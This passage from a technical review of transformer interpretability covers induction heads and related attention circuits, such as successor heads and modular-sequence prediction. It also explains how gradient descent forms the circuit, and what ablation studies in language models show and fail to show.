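| Average | | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

The As fit both lag 2 and lag 4, but B and C fit only lag 4. Even with $\beta = 10$, lag 4 receives 99 per cent of the weight. The head at position 8 then attends three places back, to position 5, and copies the A there, which is the correct continuation.

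The ideal method would multiply the probabilities for each lag, whereas the construction averages normalised ones. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that both methods eventually pick the same lag. They prove the key inequality for two lags and some other special cases, and support it numerically for the rest. In their experiments with a vocabulary of five tokens and sequences of length 128, trained three-layer models predicted about as well as the construction. The attention maps of the first and third layers were nearly identical to the designed ones, while the second layer collected the evidence somewhat differently. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads tested, although this does not prove that two layers can never be enough.

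The third layer can select only from the lags it learned in training, whereas an ordinary induction head searches for a matching token. The third layer would therefore fail on a sequence with a new lag.

### Successor heads

Given the prompt "If this is January, the next is", a language model has to output "February", which the prompt does not contain. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports attention heads that do this in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Such a head attends to a token from an ordered list and raises the probability of the next item.

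To find these heads, they passed a token $a$ through the embedding, the first feed-forward layer $F_1$, the head's value and output matrices and the readout matrix $U$:

$$U\, W_O W_V\, F_1(E(a))$$

The head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than every other day. Gould and colleagues call it a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens they tested, which included numbers up to 200, number words, days, months and letters.

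The first feed-forward layer seems to use a common code for an item's place in its list. The value and output matrices could in principle store each pair separately, as an associative memory does, but a common code needs less storage. "2", "32", "February", "second" and "twelve" share a component that represents a last digit of 2. A linear probe trained only on numbers could read the last digit from 94 of 102 tokens in the other lists. Many of the most important neurons in the feed-forward layer also fired at regular intervals as the numbers increased, most commonly every ten numbers.

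The head uses this code. When Gould and colleagues took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the component for 5 and added the one for 7, the head in Pythia-1.4B predicted "eighth". Edits of this kind that increased the digit succeeded in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. Edits that decreased it worked much less well, because the head has a general bias towards larger numbers that the shared components do not explain.

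The components could not steer days or letters at all. A cycle of ten fits decimal numbers but not a seven-day week. Successor heads are therefore good evidence that a feed-forward layer can prepare a token for an attention head, but weak evidence for a mechanism that handles cycles of any length.

Successor heads also do more than predict the next item in a sequence. Gould and colleagues looked at the cases in ordinary text where the Pythia successor head contributed more to the correct answer than any other head. About 43 per cent of these cases involved a successor, and 24 per cent involved completing an acronym.

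### Modular pseudo-random sequences

Counting modulo $m$ is a special case of the linear congruential generator, a simple method for producing numbers that look random:

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m$$

A linear congruential generator computes each number from the previous one as $x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m$. With $a = c = 1$, it counts upwards and returns to 0 after $m-1$. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences with many different values of $a$ and $c$. When $m$ is fixed, the model can store it in its weights, but it has to infer $a$ and $c$ from the context.

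For $m = 2048$, a single layer with one attention head and a feed-forward layer was enough. It exploits a regularity in the binary digits, which is easier to see with $m = 8$, $a = 5$ and $c = 3$:

| Number | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

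The full sequence repeats only after eight numbers, but the lowest bit repeats every two and the middle bit every four. Suppose the model has seen 0, 3, 2, 5, 4 and has to predict 7, which is 111 in binary. Four places before the answer, the sequence has 3, or 011. Its last two bits are already correct, so only the highest bit has to change.

In the trained model, the embeddings grouped numbers by their remainders modulo 2, 4 and higher powers of two, which made their low bits available. The model attended mainly to the number whose distance back was the largest power of two that fitted in the context. After $2^k$ numbers it could copy the lowest $k$ bits, and its accuracy jumped at those points. When Tao and colleagues blocked attention to every number except the one that received the most, the model could still copy the low bits but could no longer predict the high ones.

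The feed-forward layer completes the prediction. Each of its neurons responded to a regularly spaced set of possible answers, so no single neuron could identify the correct number, but the contributions of many neurons reinforced each other there. This resembles how feed-forward layers look up token pairs.

The models also learned to copy before they learned the rule. Some training sequences repeated within the context, so the models could continue them by copying, and they mastered these early. They learned later to predict sequences that had not yet repeated. However, models trained only on the longer sequences also learned the rule, so copying was not a necessary first step.

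Models needed at least three layers to handle new values of $m$. One head in the first layer attended to the largest numbers so far, which gives a rough estimate of $m$. When Tao and colleagues replaced this head's output with its output for a sequence with $m = 1024$, the model often predicted numbers below 1024, although the true $m$ was 2048. Other heads specialised in remainders for particular prime factors. Removing the head for 7, for example, left the model unable to predict digits in base 7.

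### Composing permutations

A permutation rearranges a set of states. The cyclic rule that sends $x$ to $x+1$ modulo $m$ is one example. *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model* (Forner, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the input lists $L$ permutations by name, followed by a starting state, and the model must write down the state after each permutation. Suppose permutation 1 sends state 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, while permutation 2 swaps states 1 and 2. If the input lists permutations 1, 2, 1 and the starting state 1, the correct output is 2, 1, 2.

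The permutation needed at each step is always exactly $L$ positions back, so attention can find it by counting. It uses rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys according to their position so that the score depends on the distance between them. A module similar to a gated feed-forward layer then applies the permutation to the current state. It holds one trainable matrix $M_a$ for each permutation $a$ and computes

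$$z = \Big(\sum_a o_a M_a\Big)\, e_s$$

where $o_a$ is the attention given to permutation $a$ and $e_s$ is the one-hot vector of the current state. The result is a product of what attention has found and the current state, so it can depend on their combination.

Forner and colleagues describe training with three averages. $A$ is the attention on the correct permutation, $R$ measures how well each matrix matches its own permutation, and $S$ measures how well it matches the others. Up to a common factor and constants, their equations give

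$$\frac{dA}{d\alpha} \propto A(1-A)(R-S), \qquad \frac{d(R-S)}{d\alpha} \propto A$$

where $\alpha$ is training time. Attention can improve only once the matrices have begun to differ, and the matrices separate quickly only once attention finds the right permutation. At the start $A$ is just $1/L$ and $R-S$ is zero, so both change slowly. The matrices first learn a mixture of all permutations, and then the two parts improve together rapidly.

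Accuracy on the final state rises even more abruptly because errors accumulate across steps. With ten states and 20 steps, their approximation implies that raising accuracy on each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises accuracy on the final state from about 19 to 82 per cent.

The design imposes this division of labour, because the embeddings and attention values are fixed, attention can use only position, and only the matrices can store the permutations. The model therefore explains how two such parts can learn together, but not whether an ordinary transformer would divide the work the same way.

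### Periods that were not in the training data

An induction head does not rely on a block's period, so it should also work on periods not seen in training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, trained transformers to continue repeated blocks of digits with periods of 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. On the unseen period of 7, a model with rotary encodings remained highly accurate, while one with absolute position vectors did much worse. On periods of 2, 3, 11 and 12, the rotary model lost some accuracy but still did better overall. These results are consistent with token matching, since attention scores based on distance make it easy to find the previous token anywhere in the text, but Liu and colleagues did not look for an induction circuit.

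Their main task is much harder. The input contains two digit sequences with periods $P_1$ and $P_2$, and the model has to add them digit by digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, adding 1 2 3 1 2 3 and 1 2 1 2 1 2 gives 2 4 4 3 3 5. The output stops after one full combined cycle, so an induction head has no earlier occurrence of the answer to copy. At every step, the model has to select the right digit from each sequence and apply a stored addition rule.

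In training, both periods were between 4 and 14, but Liu and colleagues left out all combinations in which both were between 8 and 11. They tested the models on these held-out combinations and on combinations with at least one period outside the training range. Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

| Transformer | Trained combinations | Held-out combinations | Periods outside the range |
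|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 94.7% | 29.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 layers | 99.8% | 36.4% | 24.4% |
| 7 layers | 99.9% | 57.2% | 32.7% |

The three-layer model had not learned a rule that works for any period. With a narrower range of periods and only two combinations left out, its accuracy on held-out combinations rose to 56.5 per cent, but its accuracy outside the range stayed at 22.7 per cent. Two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV, had a much smaller accuracy gap between old and new periods, but they reached only 49.5 and 64.4 per cent on the training combinations.

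Liu and colleagues argue that rotary encodings cannot represent rules of this kind, because a rule that repeats need not depend on the distance between two positions. As they partly acknowledge, their argument covers only the position encoding, and not the feed-forward layers, which could store the addition table, or attention's ability to compare tokens. The improvement from three to seven layers also suggests that the three-layer result is not a fixed limit.

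The number of different periods in training may matter more. Tao and colleagues found that their models handled a new value of $m$ well when the number of different values in the training data was at least about a quarter of the new value, and their largest experiment used 32,768 values. Liu and colleagues trained on only 105 combinations of periods. The tasks are too different to compare directly. Tao and colleagues' new values of $m$ also mostly lay within the training range, so they correspond to the held-out combinations in the table, not to the periods outside the range.

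## How gradient descent forms the circuit

At the start of training, a transformer has neither a previous-token head nor an induction head, and neither is much use alone. If the first layer copies each token one position forward but no later head reads the copies, the predictions stay the same. If a second-layer head looks for copies of the current token before the first layer has learned to make them, it finds almost nothing. Small improvements to either part therefore barely lower the loss, which stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops abruptly. In Edelman and colleagues' experiments, the loss plateaued while the models predicted from the frequencies of single states, before they learned to count pairs. Language models show a similar drop early in training. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so it is not obvious how it gets off the plateau.

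### Two numbers that have to grow together

Gibson and colleagues studied this question in a two-layer attention-only model, trained on a new ten-state Markov chain for every sequence. No state is special in this task, so a single number can stand for each block of a weight matrix. When they trained the model, only two of the numbers that control attention changed noticeably. The first, $d$, is the extra score that a position in layer 1 gives to the position before it. The second, $b$, is the strength with which layer 2 matches the current token against what layer 1 has collected. At position $i$, the previous token receives a layer-1 weight of

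$$\frac{e^d}{i-1+e^d}$$

and every other available position receives $1/(i-1+e^d)$. The layer-2 score of position $i$ is $b$ times the current token's share of this weighted average.

When both numbers are zero, both heads attend evenly and the model predicts the token frequencies. When both are large, the model is the two-head circuit. The next table shows the results for intermediate values at position 100 with $b = 5$, leaving out small differences in how often the current token occurred earlier.

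| $d$ | Extra layer-1 weight on the previous token | Layer-2 weight of a match, relative to a non-match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 20 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 98 |

If $b$ were zero, the last column would be 1 in every row. Even with a strong $b$, raising $d$ from 0 to 1 hardly strengthens the preference for matches, while raising $d$ from 3 to 5 makes it about nine times as strong.

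If long-run averages replace the counts in each sequence, the first term in the loss that depends on $b$ or $d$ is proportional to $bd$. The slope with respect to $b$ is then proportional to $d$, and the slope with respect to $d$ is proportional to $b$. Both slopes are zero at the start. The loss would also fall if $b$ and $d$ both became negative, so this approximation does not explain why training always produces the induction circuit and never the version in which both are negative.

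### Two small biases in the data

In a finite sequence, the counts do not match their long-run averages exactly, and this adds terms that depend on $b$ or $d$ alone. The model's prediction is a weighted mixture of the last token, each head's average, and the second head's average of the first head's outputs. Repeating the last token is a poor guess on average, so its weight quickly falls to zero and the other three have about a third each. Near this point, the loss is approximately

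$$L(b,d) \approx L_0 - \frac{I \log N}{3N}\, b\,(1+d) - \frac{F}{3N}\, d$$

where $L_0$ is the loss from predicting token frequencies, $N$ is the sequence length, and $I$ and $F$ are positive constants that depend on how the chains are drawn.

The term in $b$ comes from a weak trace of the previous token in evenly spread attention. If B often follows A, there is usually an A just before each B, so the layer-1 average at a B contains slightly more A than the average elsewhere. A second head that searches for A will therefore attend slightly more to the Bs, which are good predictions. The excess is about $1/i$ at position $i$, and the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$ is roughly $\log N$.

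The term in $d$ instead arises because, averaged over these random chains, the next token is slightly more likely than chance to equal the token before the current one. For ten states, $F$ is $9/110$, or about 0.08. In the formula for $F$, this excess comes from tokens that tend to repeat. After A A, a third A is more likely than usual because the repetition is evidence that this chain often goes from A to A. The first head can use this pattern by contributing directly to the prediction. This direct contribution is what first raises $d$, although the finished circuit does not use it.

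Gradient descent then changes the two numbers at the rates

$$\dot b \approx \frac{I \log N}{3N}, \qquad \dot d \approx \frac{F}{3N} + \frac{I \log N}{3N}\, b$$

If the ten states are about equally common, $I$ is also roughly 0.08. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, $b$ therefore initially grows about seven times as fast as $d$. Once both reach a size of about one, the loss falls steeply.

To test this account, Gibson and colleagues redrew the second-to-last token of each finished sequence at random, which removes the correlation behind $F$ but leaves the longer-range statistics intact. With $F = 0$, $d$ can grow only through its coupling to $b$. The equations therefore predict that $b$ still grows in proportion to training time $t$, while $d$ grows in proportion to $t^2$ instead of $t$. The reduced model matched this prediction and still formed the circuit, so the second bias speeds up the early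 growth of $d$ but is not essential.

### The predicted delay and its limits

Because $b$ grows faster, the length of the plateau depends mainly on how long $b$ takes to reach a size of about one. This gives a delay of

$$\tau \propto \frac{N}{\log N}$$

so going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should lengthen the plateau by a factor of about 1.8. The formula assumes that the model trains only on the prediction after the last token. Language models train on the prediction at every position, and the early positions have short contexts where the biases are stronger. Averaging over all positions changes the delay to $N/(\log N)^2$, and doubling the length then increases it by a factor of about 1.65.

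Gibson and colleagues checked these predictions in a less restricted model with trained embeddings, full attention matrices and a feed-forward readout after the second attention layer. The results depended on the optimiser and the position encoding:

| Position encoding | Optimiser | Training on | Delay as sequences get longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative biases | Plain gradient descent | last position | grows as $N/\log N$ |
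| Relative biases | Plain gradient descent | every position | consistent with $N/(\log N)^2$ |
| Relative biases | AdamW | every position | roughly constant |
| Relative biases | AdamW | last position | still varies with $N$ |
| Rotary | AdamW | either | does not follow the predictions |

AdamW divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If longer sequences only shrink the gradients, this division cancels the effect, which would explain the constant delay. The paper attributes the fourth row's result to noise from the small batches of 64 sequences. The theory also fails with rotary encodings because they build position into the same query and key weights that compare tokens, so training can no longer adjust $d$ separately.

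Growth also depends on the size of the initial weights. With large initial weights, $b$ grew much faster and $d$ grew quadratically even on unaltered data. With small ones, neither followed the simple growth laws. Language models usually combine an optimiser like AdamW with rotary encodings, so the formula is a poor guide to how long their plateaus last. The explanation for why the plateau ends could still apply to them, since it requires only some weak correlation that favours each half of the circuit.

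### Output first, previous token last

The reduced model does not need to learn how to turn an attended token into a prediction, because its outputs are already distributions over tokens. Bietti and colleagues studied a model that does need to learn this, and found that it learns this first. In their experiment without a feed-forward layer, they froze different matrices for the first 300 training steps. When they froze the output matrix $W_O^{(2)}$, the two key matrices learned nothing. When they froze both key matrices, the output matrix still learned the correct associations, although accuracy stayed poor.

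The output matrix can learn while attention is spread evenly because the correct answer is always in the context. If "a" is a trigger and "b" has followed it before, the average over the sequence always includes "b", while other characters appear only as often as usual. Raising the logits of the tokens in this average therefore lowers the loss a little. Shifting attention between positions helps only once the output matrix has learned to raise the logits of attended tokens.

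The key matrix that matches tokens was easier to learn first than the previous-token key matrix. Training both together seemed to work better than training either alone. The previous-token matrix also learned its links for the first 64 positions much faster than for later ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest this is because the model only needs to store a trigger's first appearance, which usually comes early. A second reason may be that an untrained head at position $i$ gives its predecessor a weight of only $1/i$, which weakens the gradient at later positions.

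When the training data had few triggers, or only rare ones, the output matrix seemed to limit the speed of learning, because the model had fewer examples of successors to learn from. Random triggers instead slowed the learning of the key matrices, which then had to store matches for many more characters.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves the same order. In its task, the model sees $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and has to produce that item's label. The model has two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and it represents items, labels and positions as vectors of length $D$. It has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 for $D = 64$, but if they all start at zero, 19 numbers are enough to describe them throughout training. Only three of these numbers become large, and they correspond to the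 output, the matching and the attention to the previous token. When the other 16 were held at zero, the circuit formed slightly sooner.

The three numbers emerge in a fixed order:

1. **Output.** Evenly spread attention returns the average of everything in the context, including the correct label with a weight of about $1/(2N)$. The gradient is proportional to $1/N$, so this step takes time proportional to $N$.
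2. **Matching.** Each label comes right after its item, so the first layer's average at the label contains a little of that item. This signal has a size of order $1/N$, and the second layer gives the position a weight of the same order, so the gradient is proportional to $1/N^2$.
3. **Previous token.** Once the other two are in place, sharper attention to the previous token improves the prediction directly, and the last number rises quickly.

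The total time is therefore proportional to $N^2$. Doubling the context makes the plateau four times as long, compared with less than twice as long in the Markov chain model. The data can explain most of this difference. In a ten-state chain, about one position in ten follows an earlier occurrence of the current state, however long the sequence is. In the labelling task, only one of the $N$ pairs is relevant, so useful positions become rarer as the context grows. The items and labels are also independent, so there is no correlation like the one that gives $d$ its head start.

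Ordinary text probably lies between these cases, since some words recur constantly and others only once. Rare words also tend to come in bursts, and Muşat and colleagues suggest that this speeds up learning by shortening the distance between an item and its earlier occurrence.

### Steep drops and slow starts

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) examines what a network learns before the drop. The network had two attention layers and a final feed-forward classifier. Each sequence contained eight labelled items, and there were 32 possible labels. Accuracy on new items first rose slowly, while neither attention map had visible structure. During this phase the network learned to guess one of the labels in the context, which raises the chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label then appeared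 together, exactly when accuracy jumped.

The early guessing comes with more attention to labels in general, but the induction head can form without that attention, even though it usually develops first. Reddy built a model of the circuit with three attention parameters, one of which directs attention to all labels. The abrupt jump still occurred when that parameter was fixed at zero.

Reddy attributes the jump to cliffs in the loss, which arise because the circuit nests nonlinear steps inside one another. One softmax produces the previous-token weights, which go into the scores of a second softmax, and the classifier passes the second's output through a third. The table for $b$ and $d$ shows that, with the first two nested, equal steps in $d$ have little effect at first and a very large one later. The nesting explains why the drop is steep and the small biases explain how training reaches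 the edge of the cliff, so the two explanations are compatible. Gibson and colleagues also describe a cliff in their model.

A long plateau can also have a cause that does not involve two layers waiting for each other. Wang and colleagues trained their first layer alone until it was a perfect previous-token head, then froze it and trained the second layer. The target had two parts. One was the token two places before the last, which a head can find by position, and the other was the output of an induction head. The second layer learned them in four phases:

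- The loss on the fixed-position part fell by at least 99 per cent, while at least 99 per cent of the loss on the induction part remained.
- The induction part stayed on a plateau.
- The induction head emerged suddenly.
- Both losses converged to zero.

The plateau lasts for a time proportional to

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\, L\, \log(1/\sigma)}{w^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the fixed-position part relative to the induction part, $L$ the sequence length, $\sigma$ the size of the initial weights and $w$ the sharpness of the target induction head. Reducing the initial weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the plateau, and raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 makes it four times as long.

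The factor $\log(1/\sigma)$ comes from the induction head, whose score contains the product of a query weight and a key weight. The gradient on each weight is therefore proportional to the other. Both start near zero and grow exponentially, so their growth is barely visible for a long time and then looks like a jump. The other head's position penalty enters its score only once and has no such delay. The reduced model with $b$ and $d$ omits this effect because it merges queries and keys into one number. The effect may partly explain why the fuller version of that model departed from the simple growth laws when its initial weights were small.

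Wang and colleagues call the fixed-position part a 4-gram and describe the sequence as a transition from "lazy" to "rich" mechanisms. Their 4-gram is a rule for copying from a fixed distance, not a table of memorised phrases such as a feed-forward layer might store. The two heads learn independently, and the simple rule delays the induction head only because it makes up a larger share of the target. In Edelman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the simple solution itself seemed to interfere with learning the induction head.

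### A benchmark without shortcuts

Many artificial tasks let a model succeed without an induction head, by memorising answers or exploiting some special property of the matching token. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) introduces a task that prevents both. The context consists of $T$ independent random vectors. The final vector, the query, is correlated with one earlier vector at a random position, and the model has to output the vector right after that one. There are no fixed pairs to memorise, and the matching vector has the same distribution as all the others, so the model can identify it only by comparing it with the query.

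Gonon and colleagues trained standard Llama 3 and GPT-2 architectures on the task, with between 2 and 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. Scores for previous-token and induction behaviour stayed near chance during a plateau, then rose almost to 1 just as the loss fell. The previous-token heads were always in an earlier layer than the induction heads. Poor training settings changed the timing of the drop or prevented learning, but every model that solved the task had high scores for both kinds of head. These architectures contain feed-forward layers, so the abrupt formation of both kinds of head is not limited to attention-only models. The scores measure only attention, so they cannot show what the feed-forward layers contributed.

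The trained network also learned to classify handwritten characters from examples in the context when only its input and output maps were retrained. It reached 90 per cent accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train from scratch. A recurrent network and three other kinds of sequence model without attention did much worse on the original task, even with 30 times as many training steps.

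The mathematical part of the paper starts after the difficult step. It fixes a perfect previous-token head and the correct value map, makes the match exact, and trains only the matrix $W$ that compares the query with earlier vectors. Many choices of $W$ give a small loss. Under certain conditions, gradient descent approaches the direction of the max-margin solution $\hat W$, the smallest matrix with which the true match outscores every other position by at least 1. The size of $W$ meanwhile grows without limit:

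$$\|W(\tau)\| \approx \frac{\|\hat W\|}{2}\,\log \tau$$

after $\tau$ training steps. Attention therefore keeps getting sharper, but slowly: $W$ is only twice as large after a million steps as after a thousand. This gives a reason why trained induction heads can come close to the hard matching of the hand-built circuit without ever reaching it. The theorem assumes that training succeeds in driving the loss to zero. In some experiments the direction of $W$ had a cosine similarity of only 0.8 to 0.95 with the max-margin solution when training ended. Gonon and colleagues leave the sharp drop in deeper transformers as an open question.

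### What the proofs assume

Most proofs that gradient descent finds the circuit assume that its parts are trained in stages rather than all at once. Bietti and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and nearly orthogonal embeddings, three gradient steps are enough if they update the output matrix, the matching matrix and the previous-token matrix in that order. They prove that each gradient contains the right signal once the preceding matrix is in place, but they assume the order. The freezing experiments suggest that ordinary training follows this order. Wang and colleagues use the reverse order, training the previous-token head first, so their proof does not show which part ordinary training would learn first. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that a two-layer model can learn to predict Markov chains in context. According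 to Muşat and colleagues, it also relies on staged training.

Muşat and colleagues train the three numbers together, so the order in which they are learned emerges from training. But they assume that all inputs are exactly orthogonal, that the weights start at zero, that only these three numbers can change, and that the question is always about the last pair. The last assumption affects the timing. An earlier label has fewer tokens before it, so evenly spread attention gives its item more weight, and averaging over all pairs would probably shorten the plateau by a factor of about $\log N$. The equations for $b$ and $d$ also describe simultaneous training, but they only approximate it near the starting point and don't prove that it converges.

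These analyses have one omission in common:

| Study | Feed-forward layers in the analysis | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | removed for the freezing experiment, linear elsewhere | one matrix at a time in the proof |
| Reddy | only a classifier after attention | all parts together |
| Gibson and colleagues | replaced by four mixing weights after attention | all parts together |
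| Wang and colleagues | removed | first layer, then second |
| Muşat and colleagues | removed | three numbers together in the timing proof |
| Gonon and colleagues | removed | the matching matrix only |

*What One Cannot, Two Can* is the exception, because its construction depends on a feed-forward block between the two attention layers. However, its convergence proof covers only chains of order 1 and takes the output of that block as given. At order 1 the block is barely needed, because the context code it computes is just the current token, which is already in the residual stream. The theorem therefore does not show that gradient descent can find the threshold trick that makes the construction work for longer contexts.

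Leaving out the feed-forward layers is reasonable for one-token matching, which attention can do alone. But the resulting theory does not describe the circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced, which ran mainly through the first feed-forward layer. They leave this layer out of the theory because, they argue, attention can write the current and previous tokens into separate subspaces without it. This explains why the layer is unnecessary, but not why training makes use of it.

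A possible explanation is that the feed-forward layer is active from the start. Even with random weights, it adds a scrambled version of the current and previous tokens to the residual stream, and the second attention layer can learn to read that version as well as the original. Dong and colleagues' models with frozen random feed-forward layers retrieved values perfectly, so untrained feed-forward layers at least do not prevent retrieval. If this is right, the induction head could form without the feed-forward layer first going through its own plateau.

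When the feed-forward layer must instead compute something specific, such as the code for a longer context or the nonlinear pair codes of the recall circuit, it helps prediction only if attention delivers the right tokens and a later layer uses the result. This adds a third factor to the product $bd$ and could make the plateau longer. Forner and colleagues' permutation model, in which attention and a gated module improve together after a slow start, is the closest to an analysis of this case, but its attention never has to match tokens.

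## Induction circuits in language models trained on text

The theories of how training forms the induction circuit apply to models simple enough to describe with a few numbers. In a language model trained on text, nobody knows in advance which heads matter, so researchers first have to find the circuit and then test whether the model depends on it.

### Finding the circuit in the weights

Elhage and colleagues began with a two-layer attention-only model, where products of weight matrices show how strongly one head's output enters another head's keys. For a head in layer 2, let $S_2 = W_Q^\top W_K$, the matrix that produces its attention scores. For a head in layer $l$, let $C_l = W_O W_V$, the matrix that determines what it copies. Their measure of key composition is

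$$\frac{\|S_2\, C_1\|}{\|S_2\|\;\|C_1\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. One layer-1 head stood out. It attended mainly to the previous token, and several layer-2 heads used its output in their keys.

A software bug made the original plot respond strongly to this kind of composition and hide others. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even this small model has more than the minimal circuit.

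A large product shows only that the second head reads what the first one writes, not that it looks for equal tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore examined two larger matrices, with $E$ as the embedding matrix and $U$ as the readout matrix:

$$M_{\text{match}} = E^\top S_2\, C_1 E, \qquad M_{\text{copy}} = U\, C_2 E$$

The first matrix gives the attention score for every pairing of a current token with the token before the attended position. The second gives the effect of every attended token on every logit. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens matches itself, in the first matrix, or raises its own logits, in the second. In all the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive. This is strong evidence of matching and copying but not proof, because a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some attended tokens.

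Their ablation of value paths hardly changed the loss, and it showed that single heads in layer 2 mattered most. Because the ablation held all attention patterns fixed, it could not test key composition. The evidence for key composition comes from the weights.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more direct test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood's researchers replaced one head's attention in a two-layer attention-only model with an idealised pattern, and measured how much of the damage from ablating that head this undid:

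| Idealised attention | Share of the loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head: exactly one token back | 99% |
| Induction head: start token and one-token matches | about 65% |
| Induction head: two-token matches added | about 75% |

The two-token rule is [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], so this head does some order-2 matching. The replacement did not change the head's value and output weights, so the missing quarter must come from where the head attends. Longer or approximate matches are plausible explanations.

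### Scoring heads and the bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour and looked for them in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They generated 25 random tokens and repeated them four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to tokens that followed the current token in earlier repeats. Its copying score measures how much the head's output, multiplied directly by the readout matrix, raises the logit of the attended token compared with the others.

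The copying score leaves out all later layers. A head could therefore be important and still score low if its output affected the prediction only after a later feed-forward layer transformed it.

In the small attention-only models, induction heads were in the last layer. In five- and six-layer models with feed-forward layers, more of them were in the second-to-last layer, and in models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half. Tom Lieberum applied the same criterion to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards, such as one in layer 21 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL. About twenty feed-forward layers change the residual stream before it reaches that head, and more than twenty change it afterwards.

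In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared within a short period early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the main series. The loss fell more steeply during this period, leaving a visible bump in the curve. Over 75 per cent of the final gap between the loss at token 50 and at token 500 also formed in this period. The predictions changed in ways consistent with copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

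The timing alone does not show that the heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, so the heads' formation and the improvement may be further apart in time than they appear. Smeared keys shifted both changes together, but mostly in small models.

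After the bump, the gap in loss between tokens 50 and 500 was about as large in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter model. Larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which this comparison leaves out. The claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning therefore has little bearing on how large models use short contexts.

### Why feed-forward layers weaken the ablation evidence

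Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations, all in small models. Their main method records every attention pattern in one run, then removes one head's output in a second run while forcing all the other heads to keep their recorded patterns. This measures what an induction head copies, but not the main contribution of a previous-token head, which is to change a later head's attention.

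Almost all in-context learning in the small attention-only models came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the in-context score, because it made ordinary prediction worse and left more room for copying to improve the predictions.

This method suits attention-only models unusually well. With attention patterns fixed and the final normalisation ignored, their logits are the sum of a term for the current token and terms for the heads. The current-token term cannot use the context, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. Removing a head subtracts its terms from the logits.

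Feed-forward layers break this sum. Suppose two heads each deliver a signal of 1, $u = v = 1$, and a feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)$$

The output is 1 with both heads present, stays at 1 if either is removed, and falls to 0 only if both are removed, so removing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters. If the layer instead computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)$, removing either head reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each appears responsible for the whole output. Olsson and colleagues add that removing a head can also disrupt neurons by shifting their usual input, even if the head had no meaningful role.

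"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats its ablations as only suggestive in models with feed-forward layers. It includes no ablations of full-scale models, because the computation required grows faster than model size, so its evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning in those models is mainly correlational. It also includes no ablations of feed-forward layers.

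### Matching by meaning

Some heads that copy random tokens do more on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues describe three in their 40-layer model:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, the translation head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word, even where the word order differed. Its direct effect on the correct logit was often weak, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output further. The pattern-matching head processed lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65 per cent of its attention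 went to earlier lines of the same type. These are selected examples, so they show what induction heads can do but not how often they do it.

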